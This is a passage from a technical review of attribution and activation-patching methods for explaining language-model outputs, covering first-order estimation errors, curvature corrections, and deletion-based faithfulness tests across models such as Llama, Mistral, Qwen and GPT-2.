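| Difference at the altered word | Large | Large |
| Difference at the final position | None | Large |
| Restoring the altered word's state | Restores the answer | No effect |
| Restoring the final position's state | No effect | Restores the answer |

With the same model and edit, restoring the activation at the altered word has the most effect in early layers, while restoring it at the final position has the most effect in late layers. Attribution patching gives the same pattern in this model. After layer 10, the activation difference at the altered word is still large, but the gradient there is zero because no later layer uses that activation. A map of activation distances alone would therefore still highlight the word in layers where it no longer affects the output.

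In a real model, replacing the final position's state at the last layer gives exactly the other prompt's prediction, so the gap always closes by that layer. Only how quickly it closes is informative. In Qwen1.5-4B, a third of the gap had closed a quarter of the way through the layers, which suggests that a good part of the wording's effect had reached the final position by then.

The preference for early layers in the arithmetic experiments may also have a mechanical cause. A model that writes out its reasoning attends to the prompt's states at every layer each time it produces a token. If the patch covers the whole prompt, restoring the states at layer 1 corrects nearly everything the model will attend to. Restoring them at layer 30 leaves the perturbed states in the layers below, where they can still affect every token after the first. Recovery would then fall with depth in almost any model.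 For a single-token answer, the same patch would work equally well at every layer.

Han and colleagues patched only the positions where the two prompts differed. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 flipped problems for Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the failures are localised in Llama-3-8B and spread over many layers in the other two.

A fault in the patching seems at least as likely. Restoring all the altered words near the input almost recreates the clean prompt, so it should work in any model, however widely the failure spreads later. A rate of zero suggests that the positions didn't match, which is a real risk with edits such as "5 dollars" for "\$5". The models also split text into tokens differently, so the mismatch could be worse in some than in others. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were also among the models that failed the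 80% check, though that check used a slightly different version of Mistral-7B. Han and colleagues report no equivalent check.

They also removed one attention or feed-forward block at a time from the perturbed run by setting its output to zero. In Mistral-7B, removing some attention block restored the answer in 27 of the 60 problems, and removing some feed-forward block did so in 21. In Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers were 24 and 29. They therefore describe attention as the main cause of failure in Mistral-7B and the feed-forward blocks as the main cause in Qwen2.5-7B, but differences of five or six problems are weak support for that. Some of the restored answers could also be luck, because a problem counted as restored if removing any one of about 30 blocks produced the right answer.

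Layers may be too coarse a unit. Chan and colleagues patched the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 one at a time, after replacing tokens at random or shuffling them. They gave each head a copying score, based on how often it raises the probability of the token it reads. Patching heads with higher scores generally recovered more of the lost performance. After they accounted for each head's layer and overall strength, the rank correlation was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. Averaging over a layer would therefore hide systematic differences between its heads, though the correlation doesn't prove that copying causes them.

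### Do the measures pick out the same layers?

| Measure | Study | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gradient × activation | Asante and colleagues | Embeddings, on average (other depths pooled) |
| Gradient norm × distance | Liu and Chu | Late layers |
| Cosine divergence | Labiosa and colleagues | Early in two models, late in three |
| Difference between logit-lens predictions | Han and colleagues | Late layers, when the answer flips |
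| Recovery from restoring the prompt's states | Labiosa and colleagues | Early layers |
| Reduction in the gap from replacing one state | Liu and Chu | Late layers |

Labiosa and colleagues made the only direct comparison between divergence and patching. The rank correlation between the two across layers was −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B, so restoring clean states tended to help least at the layers with large divergence. The correlation was −0.75 in Mistral-7B, +0.39 in Gemma-2-9B and about zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but these three models had failed the patching check, so their results are weak evidence either way.

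The negative correlation makes sense for Llama-3-8B, where divergence grows with depth and recovery falls. It is puzzling for Phi-3.5, because both divergence and recovery are supposed to be highest in its early layers, which should produce a positive correlation. The findings would be consistent if divergence dropped sharply just after the embeddings and then rose slowly through the remaining layers, but Labiosa and colleagues don't discuss the conflict.

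The correlations are also less certain than they look. Neighbouring layers have similar values, and Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each model provides only about three to five independent observations. They nevertheless report p-values below 0.001, although even a perfect negative ranking of five independent observations would have a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or about 0.017. Any two quantities that change steadily with depth in opposite directions would also give a strong negative correlation, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

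Still, the evidence is enough to reject the assumption that the layers that diverge most are responsible. In Llama-3-8B, which two of the studies tested, the results suggest a sequence in which restoring clean states works best at the first few layers, predictions for flipped problems diverge at around layer 13, and hidden states keep moving further apart until the last layer. None of these studies measured changes in gradient × activation by depth on the same prompts, so it is unclear whether the largest changes would coincide with any of these stages. In a pre-norm model they needn't, since a state's score can be zero at a position that the answer depends on.

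Attempts to repair the models are another reason not to rely on any one measure to locate the fault. Labiosa and colleagues used perturbed problems to train adapters (small additions to the weights) in a few neighbouring layers at a time. The table shows the change in accuracy on perturbed problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Layers 0–4 | Worst group of layers | Deepest group |
|---|---|---|---|
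| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 (layers 10–14) | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −7.8 (layers 8–11) | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.5 | −6.4 (layers 5–9) | +1.1 |

They attribute the losses to adapters also changing how the model processes clean text, and to a change in an early layer affecting every layer after it. This is plausible, and they confirmed that early adapters disturbed the states for clean problems most. But they go too far in concluding that the layers picked out by patching are the worst places for an adapter. Patching picked out layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5, and the two groups covering those layers lost only 1.4 and 0.9 points, much less than layers 10 to 14.

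Han and colleagues had more success with early layers. After they retrained layers 3 to 5 of Llama-3-8B, the model solved 25 of the 222 problems that had flipped from right to wrong when the prompt was edited. The two studies used different training methods and different measures. Han and colleagues counted recoveries among the flipped problems, whereas Labiosa and colleagues measured accuracy on all the perturbed problems, including any that the model could solve only without the adapter.

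## How close is the score to the effect of a real intervention?

Gradient × activation and attribution patching both predict how far the target score would move if one hidden state were overwritten and the later layers rerun. Anyone with the model's weights can test these predictions by running the experiment. Their accuracy can range from nearly exact to no better than guessing, depending on the model and on what is overwritten. The effects of overwriting whole residual-stream states, which a layer-by-layer saliency map scores, are among the harder ones to predict.

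### Where first-order estimates go wrong

The Taylor expansion used earlier for zeroing a state also covers any other change $\delta$, with two error terms after the first-order estimate:

$$s(h+\delta) - s(h) = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi$$

The second derivatives $H$ are now evaluated at $h$, and $\Phi$ is the remainder, which shrinks with the cube of the length of $\delta$. The middle term is therefore most of the error for a small change, but swapping in a state from another prompt is often not a small change.

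Saturation is one cause of error. An attention head converts its match with each position into a weight between 0 and 1, and a weight near 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in the match. If only one position's match $z$ varies, the weight follows a curve like $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $z$ is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the perturbed run, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. The slope at 6 is 0.0025, so the first-order estimate from the clean run is a fall of 0.015, about 3% of the real one. At the perturbed value of 0, the slope is 0.25, so the estimated change is 1.5, about three times the real one.

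A slope that changes gradually between the two states causes a milder error. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, studied edges, the connections between a model's components. They moved an edge's activation step by step from its clean value to its perturbed one and plotted the target score. For the edges with unusually high estimates, the curve started steep and then flattened, as $a/(1+a)$ does, so the clean slope overestimated the effect.

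The method fails completely when the target is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction has moved from the clean one. This divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so every gradient there is zero, and so is every score.

Finally, the score can be far off when large effects nearly cancel. A component may raise the target directly by 10 and lower it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the second path by 10%, the estimate is $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true effect.

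Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\*, a modified version of attribution patching, to deal with saturation and cancellation:

- For saturation, it computes exactly how the attention weights change when one query or key (the vectors that a head compares to get its weights) comes from the other prompt. It then multiplies that change by the gradient with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys costs less than two forward passes.
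- For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's additions, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example with 10 and −9.9, if the second path runs through one layer of a 32-layer model, the estimate rises from 0.1 to about 0.4. The cost is one extra backward pass per layer.

Neither fix suits a signed saliency map very well. The first applies only to queries and keys, while a residual-stream state feeds many heads at once. The second discards the sign. Cancellation between direct and indirect effects also doesn't explain every miss. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons whose estimates improved greatly with the second fix. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

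Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change, not from the component itself. For feed-forward neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the final output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Inspecting a component alone therefore won't show whether its estimate is reliable.

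### Why zeroing is harder to predict than swapping

Plain gradient × activation predicts the effect of setting a state to zero, which usually moves the state much further than swapping in its counterpart from a similar prompt. If two states have the same length $\ell$ and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, the distance between them is $\ell\sqrt{2-2c}$. With $c = 0.98$, this is $0.2\,\ell$, whereas the distance to zero is $\ell$. The second-order error grows with the square of the distance, so for equal curvature it would be 25 times as large for zeroing. (The advantage disappears once the states are more than 60 degrees apart.)

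For the function $a/(1+a)$ from the earlier example, gradient × activation is less accurate when the intervention moves the activation further. Zeroing an activation of 1 lowers the output by 0.5, but the predicted drop is 0.25, half the actual drop. Zeroing an activation of 3 lowers the output by 0.75, but the predicted drop is 0.1875, a quarter of the actual drop.

Zero is also a less natural value than a state from another prompt. The model produces such states itself, so its later layers learned in training to handle similar ones. Kramár and colleagues exclude zeroing from their definition of a component's effect because it inserts values that never occur. We might therefore learn more about how the model fails than about how it uses the word, even from a perfect estimate of the effect of zeroing.

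Zhang and Wang measured first-order errors for zeroing activations and for swapping in activations from an unrelated prompt, apparently on attention heads only. Zeroing gave the larger median error in four of five comparisons. In GPT-2 the error was 13.2% for zeroing and 4.9% for swapping, but in the other three the gap was only one or two percentage points. Swapping was worse in Pythia-410M (13.3% against 9.4%).

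The gap is probably wider for the closely matched prompts used in saliency comparisons. In Gemma-2-2B, the error was 7.4% when the prompts differed in one random token, 16.1% for unrelated prompts and 18.3% for zeroing. But a small edit to the text doesn't always cause a small change inside the model. In Pythia-1B, replacing one token gave an error of 42.6%, which Zhang and Wang attribute to unusually large changes in the activations.

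Normalisation causes a separate problem for zeroing, since it makes the score exactly zero at the last layer even though deleting the final position's state has a large effect. Kramár and colleagues pass on a suggestion by their co-author Neel Nanda to treat the divisor in the normalisation as a constant during backpropagation. In the earlier example with $h = (3, 4)$ and an output of 0.6, the gradient then becomes $(0.2, 0)$ and the score is $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$, which equals the true drop. This looks like a way to improve saliency maps with little extra compute, but Kramár and colleagues leave testing it on residual-stream states to future work.

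### How well estimates match measured effects

In the best-known early comparison, Syed and colleagues plotted the estimated effect of each edge against its measured effect in a small model that completes the documentation of a Python function. The $R^2$ was 0.27, so a linear fit to the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects.

The paper concludes from the line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone doesn't support this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so the ratio is about 1.02. The estimates were therefore about as spread out as the measured effects, but poorly matched to them.

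Such estimates can still be useful for ranking. Syed and colleagues compared the highest-scoring edges with circuits (sets of edges that carry out a task) that earlier researchers had identified. On two of three tasks, their estimates matched these circuits better than ACDC did, a much slower search that patches edges one at a time. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching located the most influential neurons and attention components with less computation than any alternative they tried, in models of up to 12 billion parameters. They evaluated only the rankings, not the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes.

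The table gives the range of median errors that Zhang and Wang measured across the models they tested, before and after a second-order correction.

| What they overwrote | First-order error | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4–7% | 0.5–1.3% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4–6% | 4–6% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 33–35% | 12–16% |
| Output of a whole feed-forward block | 46% | 16% |
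| Residual-stream states | 42–45% | 14% |

The score is clearly less accurate for residual-stream states than for attention heads, which fits Kramár and colleagues' caution about such states. The residual-stream figures cover two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, and seem to come from 20 prompts each, so they may not hold for larger models.

The medians also make the score look more reliable for attention heads than it is, because most heads have little effect on any given prompt. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the average error for the five most important heads was 52% of the range of true effects.

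The correlation between estimated and measured effects can also vary greatly between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They altered the instructions, for instance by using synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They compared estimated and measured effects at layers in the part of each model that generates the movements. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5.

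In π0.5, the estimates were generally too small, and for reversed directions they could have the wrong sign. At four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were negative and about a hundred times as large in magnitude. Leaving out these edits raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.097.

Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the layers between the overwritten activation and the output. That is plausible, but a gap this large could also come from an error in the gradients. A simple test would be to insert only 1% of the difference between the two activations, at high numerical precision. If the measured effect is then about 1% of the estimate, the gradients are correct and nonlinearity explains the gap.

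### Averaging the slope and correcting for curvature

The earlier example, in which $a$ rises from 1 to 3 and $a/(1+a)$ rises by 0.25, allows a comparison of the main remedies.

| Method | Backward passes | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| First-order, clean slope | 1 | 0.5 |
| First-order, perturbed slope | 1 | 0.125 |
| Average of these two slopes | 2 | 0.3125 |
| Second-order from the clean side | 2 | 0 |
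| Second-order from the perturbed side | 2 | 0.1875 |
| Second-order in five steps | 10 | 0.243 |
| Path average, two midpoints | 2 | 0.24 |
| Exact path integral | – | 0.25 |

Integrated gradients, the path average introduced earlier, takes three steps:

1. Choose $m$ points on the straight line between the clean and perturbed states.
2. At each point, insert the intermediate state, run the later layers and compute the gradient.
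3. Average the $m$ gradients and take the dot product with $\delta$.

This takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes. Accuracy depends on where the points are as well as how many there are. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, give a formula that uses the far end of each segment. With five segments, it gives 0.215 in the example, which is worse than the result from two midpoints. In practice, they use the average of the clean and perturbed gradients, which takes less computation. They cite earlier work that found this average about as accurate as integrated gradients when the two prompts differ only in small, specific ways. It needs only one more backward pass than attribution patching, so it is an easy improvement to try first.

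The second-order correction adds the middle term of the Taylor expansion. For a state with 4,096 entries, $H$ has nearly 17 million, but Zhang and Wang avoid computing it:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ in a way that lets the software differentiate it again.
2. Take the dot product $g \cdot \delta$, a single number, and differentiate it with respect to the state. This gives the vector $H\delta$.
3. Add $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta \cdot (H\delta)$ to the first-order estimate.

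In practice this takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. The example shows how it can fail. The second derivative of $a/(1+a)$ is $-2/(1+a)^3$, or $-0.25$ at $a = 1$, so the estimate is

$$2 \times 0.25 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2^2 \times (-0.25) = 0$$

The correction has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be, because the curve bends less as $a$ increases. In this case the corrected estimate is no closer to the correct value of 0.25 than the original 0.5. The exact path integral gives 0.25.

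Zhang and Wang therefore also split the change into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K^2$, but the error of a path average that uses midpoints shrinks at the same rate.

Overshooting also happens in real models. The table shows the average error for the five most important attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary".

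| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Five steps | Path average, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The corrections work well in the first two rows, but the large errors that remain in the others are suspicious. A path average should approach the measured effect as the number of points grows, but for Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Curvature is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining error. The estimates and measurements may not refer to exactly the same intervention, but Zhang and Wang don't discuss this.

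### What the corrections cost

Measuring the effect of one component exactly takes one forward pass. Approximating it with a ten-point path average takes ten forward and ten backward passes, which is more than ten times the compute. A second-order correction for one component also takes more compute than the exact measurement. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so a ten-point average for every head takes 10,240 passes in each direction per prompt. Zhang and Wang rule this out as infeasible, but patching every head would take only 1,024 forward passes.

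The corrections save time only when one computation covers all components at once, and the result then includes interactions between them. In the earlier example where the target is $3 \times 2$, the first-order scores of 6 are exact for zeroing "teacher" or "larger" alone. Correcting both scores at once, with either method, gives an estimated drop of 3 for each. These add up to 6, the true effect of zeroing both, but each is only half the effect of zeroing that word alone.

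In an appendix, Zhang and Wang describe computing the corrections for all components together and then taking each component's share, which would mix in these interactions. They also mention exact corrections for isolated edges in one experiment, so it isn't always clear which version produced a given result.

The joint version moves all the states at a layer together from clean to perturbed. Its advantage for comparing two prompts is that the path-averaged scores add up to the actual change in the target, apart from the error of using a limited number of points. The scores divide this change among the positions, but they don't predict the effect of swapping a single state.

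Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\lvert \delta^\top H \delta \rvert}{2\, \lvert g \cdot \delta \rvert}$$

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The paper recommends correcting only the flagged components to save computation. However, computing the score already requires $H\delta$, and once $H\delta$ is available, the correction takes negligible extra computation. The score seems more useful for deciding which components to patch.

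For example, one head in GPT-2 had an effect of 0.765 on the name task, the 7th largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would have put it on the list for patching.

### Checking estimates with exact measurements

The usual way to combine the fast approximate method with the slower exact one is to compute first-order estimates for all components, sort them by absolute size and patch the top $k$. This takes $k$ extra forward passes per pair of prompts. Patching shows which of the top $k$ estimates are too high, but this approach misses any component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero.

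Kramár and colleagues check for such misses by patching random subsets of the remaining components. If patching has about the same effect whether or not the subset includes a given component, that component probably matters little. Repeating this many times gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the ranking missed.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use some of the measurements to improve the estimates of components they don't patch. Their method relies on the finding that, within a prompt, many of the errors have the same sign:

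1. Sort the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Patch a few components from each group and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median error to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

With 256 measurements per layer on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction matters much more for estimating the size of effects than for identifying the most important neurons. The sample has to include components with small estimates. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of three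 tasks.

They also tried learning each component's typical error from earlier prompts and using it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two models, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. A likely reason is that they measured components mainly on prompts where the estimates were large, so the errors they learned weren't typical. They project that, where the corrections help, learning them becomes worthwhile only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

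All of this work was on neurons and attention heads. Nobody has shown that the errors at different token positions in a residual-stream map share a sign, so the median correction might not help there.

### When to patch instead

For short prompts, the effects can often be measured directly instead of estimated. If the teacher's remark changes from "colder" to "larger", only the changed word and the six tokens after it have different states. A 32-layer model then has $7 \times 32 = 224$ differing states, and swapping each one takes 224 forward passes on a very short text. Kramár and colleagues similarly recommend ordinary patching for whole layers.

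The gradient × activation score makes more sense for long prompts and large samples. A 1,000-token prompt with an edit near the start has about 32,000 states to swap, so 200 such pairs would take over six million forward passes. A reasonable compromise is to compute the score for every state, then patch the highest-scoring states and a random sample of the rest. If the estimated and measured effects rank the states in the random sample similarly, the score is probably good enough to rank the states that weren't patched. This check has to be repeated for each new model because the two robot models behaved so differently.

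Claims about the size or sign of an effect need to be checked by patching. Typical errors exceed 40% for residual-stream states, so a token that scores 0.5 may well matter more than one that scores 0.6, and one that scores near zero may have a large effect. The same applies to a plain saliency map of a single prompt, except that the check is to zero the state. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of estimated and actual deletions suggests that the score can be used to find many of the important tokens, but not that it ranks them correctly.

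## Do high-scoring tokens really drive the output?

People usually read a saliency map as a ranking of the words in a prompt. Researchers test such a ranking by deleting or keeping the top-scored words, hiding a relevant passage in a long irrelevant text, or randomising the model's weights. In the first two tests, gradient × input often but not reliably beats a random ranking on current language models. Whether gradient-based scores beat random choice can also depend on how the prompt is worded, which matters when comparing two prompts. Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores at the input embeddings.

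### Deleting and keeping words

If the top-scored words drive the answer, deleting them should lower the target score a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. The usual names for these two properties are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $r$ is the set of top-scored words in prompt $x$,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(r)$$

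A good ranking makes the first number large and the second small.

The main weakness of these tests is that they produce text unlike the text the model was trained on. If the top-scored words in the ocean question are "Pacific", "larger" and "Atlantic", the deletion test gives the model "Is the Ocean than the Ocean? Answer yes or no." The probability of "yes" may fall because the question no longer makes sense, and removing three other words might have done the same. The test can also miss words the model relied on. If either of two words is enough for the answer, deleting only one of them changes nothing.

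A partial remedy is to compare the top-scored words with random sets of the same size, since random deletion damages the text too. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the top 20% of tokens and measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(r) - s(\varnothing)}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

where $s(\varnothing)$ is the score when the prompt contains its instructions but no text to classify. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone get 0.72, and an empty text gets 0.50. Retention is then $0.22/0.28 = 0.79$. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens and report the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation beats. A random explanation should win about 50% of the time. (It should win slightly less often on very short texts, because ties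 count as losses. If the test keeps one token out of six, a random set picks the same token a sixth of the time, and chance is about 42%.)

The random sets greatly affect the verdict. In a separate experiment on written reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with raw scores in 120 configurations. The two disagreed in 53, and in 49 of these the raw score looked good while the win rate didn't. For one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the chosen steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95 out of 1 but a win rate of 19%.

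A faithfulness figure also means little unless we know how the researchers removed the words, because the method can change the result. Filling the gaps with words from other texts, instead of just deleting, keeps the length natural but can bring in misleading words. For Llama-3.2-3B on e-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention weights fell from 86% with deletion to 43% with filled gaps, while that of the gradient explanation barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. But on short film reviews, GPT-2's gradient explanation won 53% of the time with deletion and only 22% when a mask token replaced the words.

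Across seven models and four English tasks, the gradient explanations had win rates between 29.5% and 97.2% with deletion. Their win rates were below 50% in 14 of the 28 model-task pairs, compared with 4 of 28 for attention weights. Eight of those 14 were below 45%, though some were too close to 50% to matter, such as 49.6% for one model on news topics. In four short reviews that the paper examines closely, the gradient explanations highlighted a word like "a" or "uses" instead of the adjectives. The paper doesn't give the formula for its gradient score, so we can't tell whether these results apply to the gradient norm or to gradient × input.

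Checking whether a map highlights sensible words is also an unreliable way to judge it. In three models, win rates on e-SNLI had almost no correlation with how well the top-scored tokens matched the words human annotators had marked.

### Different wordings, different reliability

The ICE paper's most important result for comparing prompts comes from an experiment in which Basu and Chakraborty reworded the instructions given to GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters).

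| Task | Accuracy by chance | GPT-2's accuracy, by wording | Gradient win rate, same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50% | 52, 59, 72, 64, 74% | 62, 55, 46, 65, 50% |
| Long film reviews | 50% | 42, 2, 20% | 58, 33, 75% |
| News topics | 25% | 47, 65, 73% | 49, 68, 47% |
| Entailment (e-SNLI) | 33% | 31, 31, 34% | 15, 24, 69% |

On every task, the gradient explanation clearly beat random tokens under at least one wording and lost to them under another. So if a perturbed prompt changes the wording, the clean and perturbed saliency maps may differ because one is less faithful, even if the model uses the same words in both prompts.

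The largest swings should be interpreted cautiously because they come from tasks that GPT-2 couldn't do. On e-SNLI its accuracy was at chance, yet its confidence was 77% and 89% under the two wordings with the lowest win rates. This suggests that it gave much the same answer regardless of the text, which can reverse the retention measure. For example, if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 with no text and 0.80 with the full text, top-scored words that raise the probability to 0.95 have a retention of $0.05/(-0.10) = -0.5$. Random words that lower it to 0.85 have a retention of $+0.5$ and win, even though the top-scored words support the answer better. This can't fully explain the low win rates, since attention weights had win rates of 64% and 96% under the same two wordings.

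The news-topic results are better evidence because GPT-2's accuracy was well above chance under all three wordings. The win rate still varied from 47% to 68%, and it was lowest under the wording with the highest accuracy.

Some of the variation may have nothing to do with wording. GPT-2's gradient win rate on long reviews is 43% in the main results, which presumably use the paper's standard wording, but 58% for that wording in this experiment. For e-SNLI, the two figures are 30% and 15%. If two runs of the same setup can differ by 15 points, the 21-point range on news topics is weaker evidence that wording matters. The experiment also covers only one old model. Faithfulness probably depends on wording, but how much it does in current models is unknown.

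A study of clean and perturbed prompts can check this by running the test on each version, which takes about 53 forward passes per prompt with 50 random sets. If the explanations win 68% of the time on the clean prompts and 47% on the perturbed ones, the difference between the maps is weak evidence of a change in the model's computation.

### Gradient × input against random rankings in six models

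In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a clearly defined gradient × input score. They zeroed the embeddings of the top-scored tokens in a "remove" test and those of all other tokens in a "keep" test, each time recording the probability of the correct next token. Varying the number of top-scored tokens gives a curve for each test. The table shows the area under the "keep" curve minus the area under the "remove" curve, so higher is better.

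| Model and task | Random | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Target propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 8.6 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reading | 1.8 | 29.2 | 61.6 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment | 1.5 | 1.7 | 11.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, facts | 7.5 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, reading | 1.3 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | −1.2 | −18.5 | 15.9 | 26.3 |
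| Qwen3-4B, facts | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reading | 1.1 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, facts | 9.8 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 31.0 |
| Mistral-7B, facts | 6.7 | 11.9 | 28.4 | 36.1 |
| Mistral-7B, reading | 0.1 | 4.8 | 47.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, facts | 7.9 | 7.6 | 10.1 | 18.2 |

Gradient × input did much better than random on the reading questions with Llama-3.1-8B and somewhat better on both Mistral tasks. In most other settings it was close to random, and in 4 of the 12 it was worse.

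This result is rather damaging because gradient × input is supposed to approximate the effect of zeroing an embedding. The test zeroes many embeddings at once, so interactions between tokens account for some of the failure. But normalisation is probably a large part of it, because all six models are pre-norm, and in such models the score can miss what the next block reads from a vector. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by averaging gradients along the path from the embedding to zero. It beat gradient × input in all 12 settings and random rankings in 11.

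Ranking tokens by their average attention weight from the last token also beat gradient × input in all 12 settings, although there are good conceptual reasons not to treat attention weights as contributions.

Jantsch and colleagues propose target propagation, which starts from the output direction for the target token and passes it backwards through the layers, as backpropagation does. It replaces the exact slopes with simpler linear rules, for instance by treating the divisor in each normalisation as fixed. For a neuron that multiplies a gate by a value, it gives half the weight to each of the two paths. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the resulting vector. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, and it performed best of all the methods compared in 10 of the 12 settings. These results come from a single run by the method's inventors, so they need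 independent confirmation.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests avoid a sharp cut-off by keeping each word with a probability equal to its score, so a word with a score of 0.9 is kept in nine out of ten samples. They then measure how much the model's output distribution changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods that give high scores overall, because they keep more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and gradient × input kept 19. Random scores did better on the sufficiency test, with 0.132 against 0.086 for gradient × input.

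Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$ of the text:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01 keep 30% of the words on average. Taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, which keep 47%. This scaling preserves the ranking and lets different methods keep equal amounts of text.

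With this correction, gradient × input beat random scores on sufficiency in all ten combinations of two 7B to 8B models and five datasets, but on comprehensiveness in only six. Gradient × input and the other methods beat random scores mainly when the test kept or removed more than half the words. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the models need that much context or the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

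They also propose a method of their own, Grad-ELLM, which works at inner layers. At layer $k$, let $g$ be the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention block's output at the last position, $v_i$ the vector that attention reads from position $i$, and $\lambda_i$ its weight. The score is

$$H_i^{(k)} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i\, g \cdot v_i\big)$$

With the model's real attention weights, this would be a first-order estimate of what position $i$ contributes through that block, so it is closely related to gradient × activation. But Grad-ELLM uses a flatter version of these weights and discards negative contributions. It had the best average on comprehensiveness for both models, while no method was clearly best on sufficiency. Since the score adds up what the last position receives at several layers, it also has the problem that inner positions hold information from many words.

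Gradient × input looked better in earlier results with the uncorrected test. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat random scores in all 18 combinations of six models and three tasks. (Two of the 18 figures are identical to four decimal places for different models, which suggests a copying error.) It is hard to say how much this result adds without knowing how many words each method kept. The paper's own method adds noise to one embedding at a time and records how much the probability of the model's prediction falls. It tries to avoid unnatural inputs by keeping the noise low enough to leave the prediction unchanged. This method scored highest in every combination, but it takes many forward passes, whereas gradient × input needs one backward pass.

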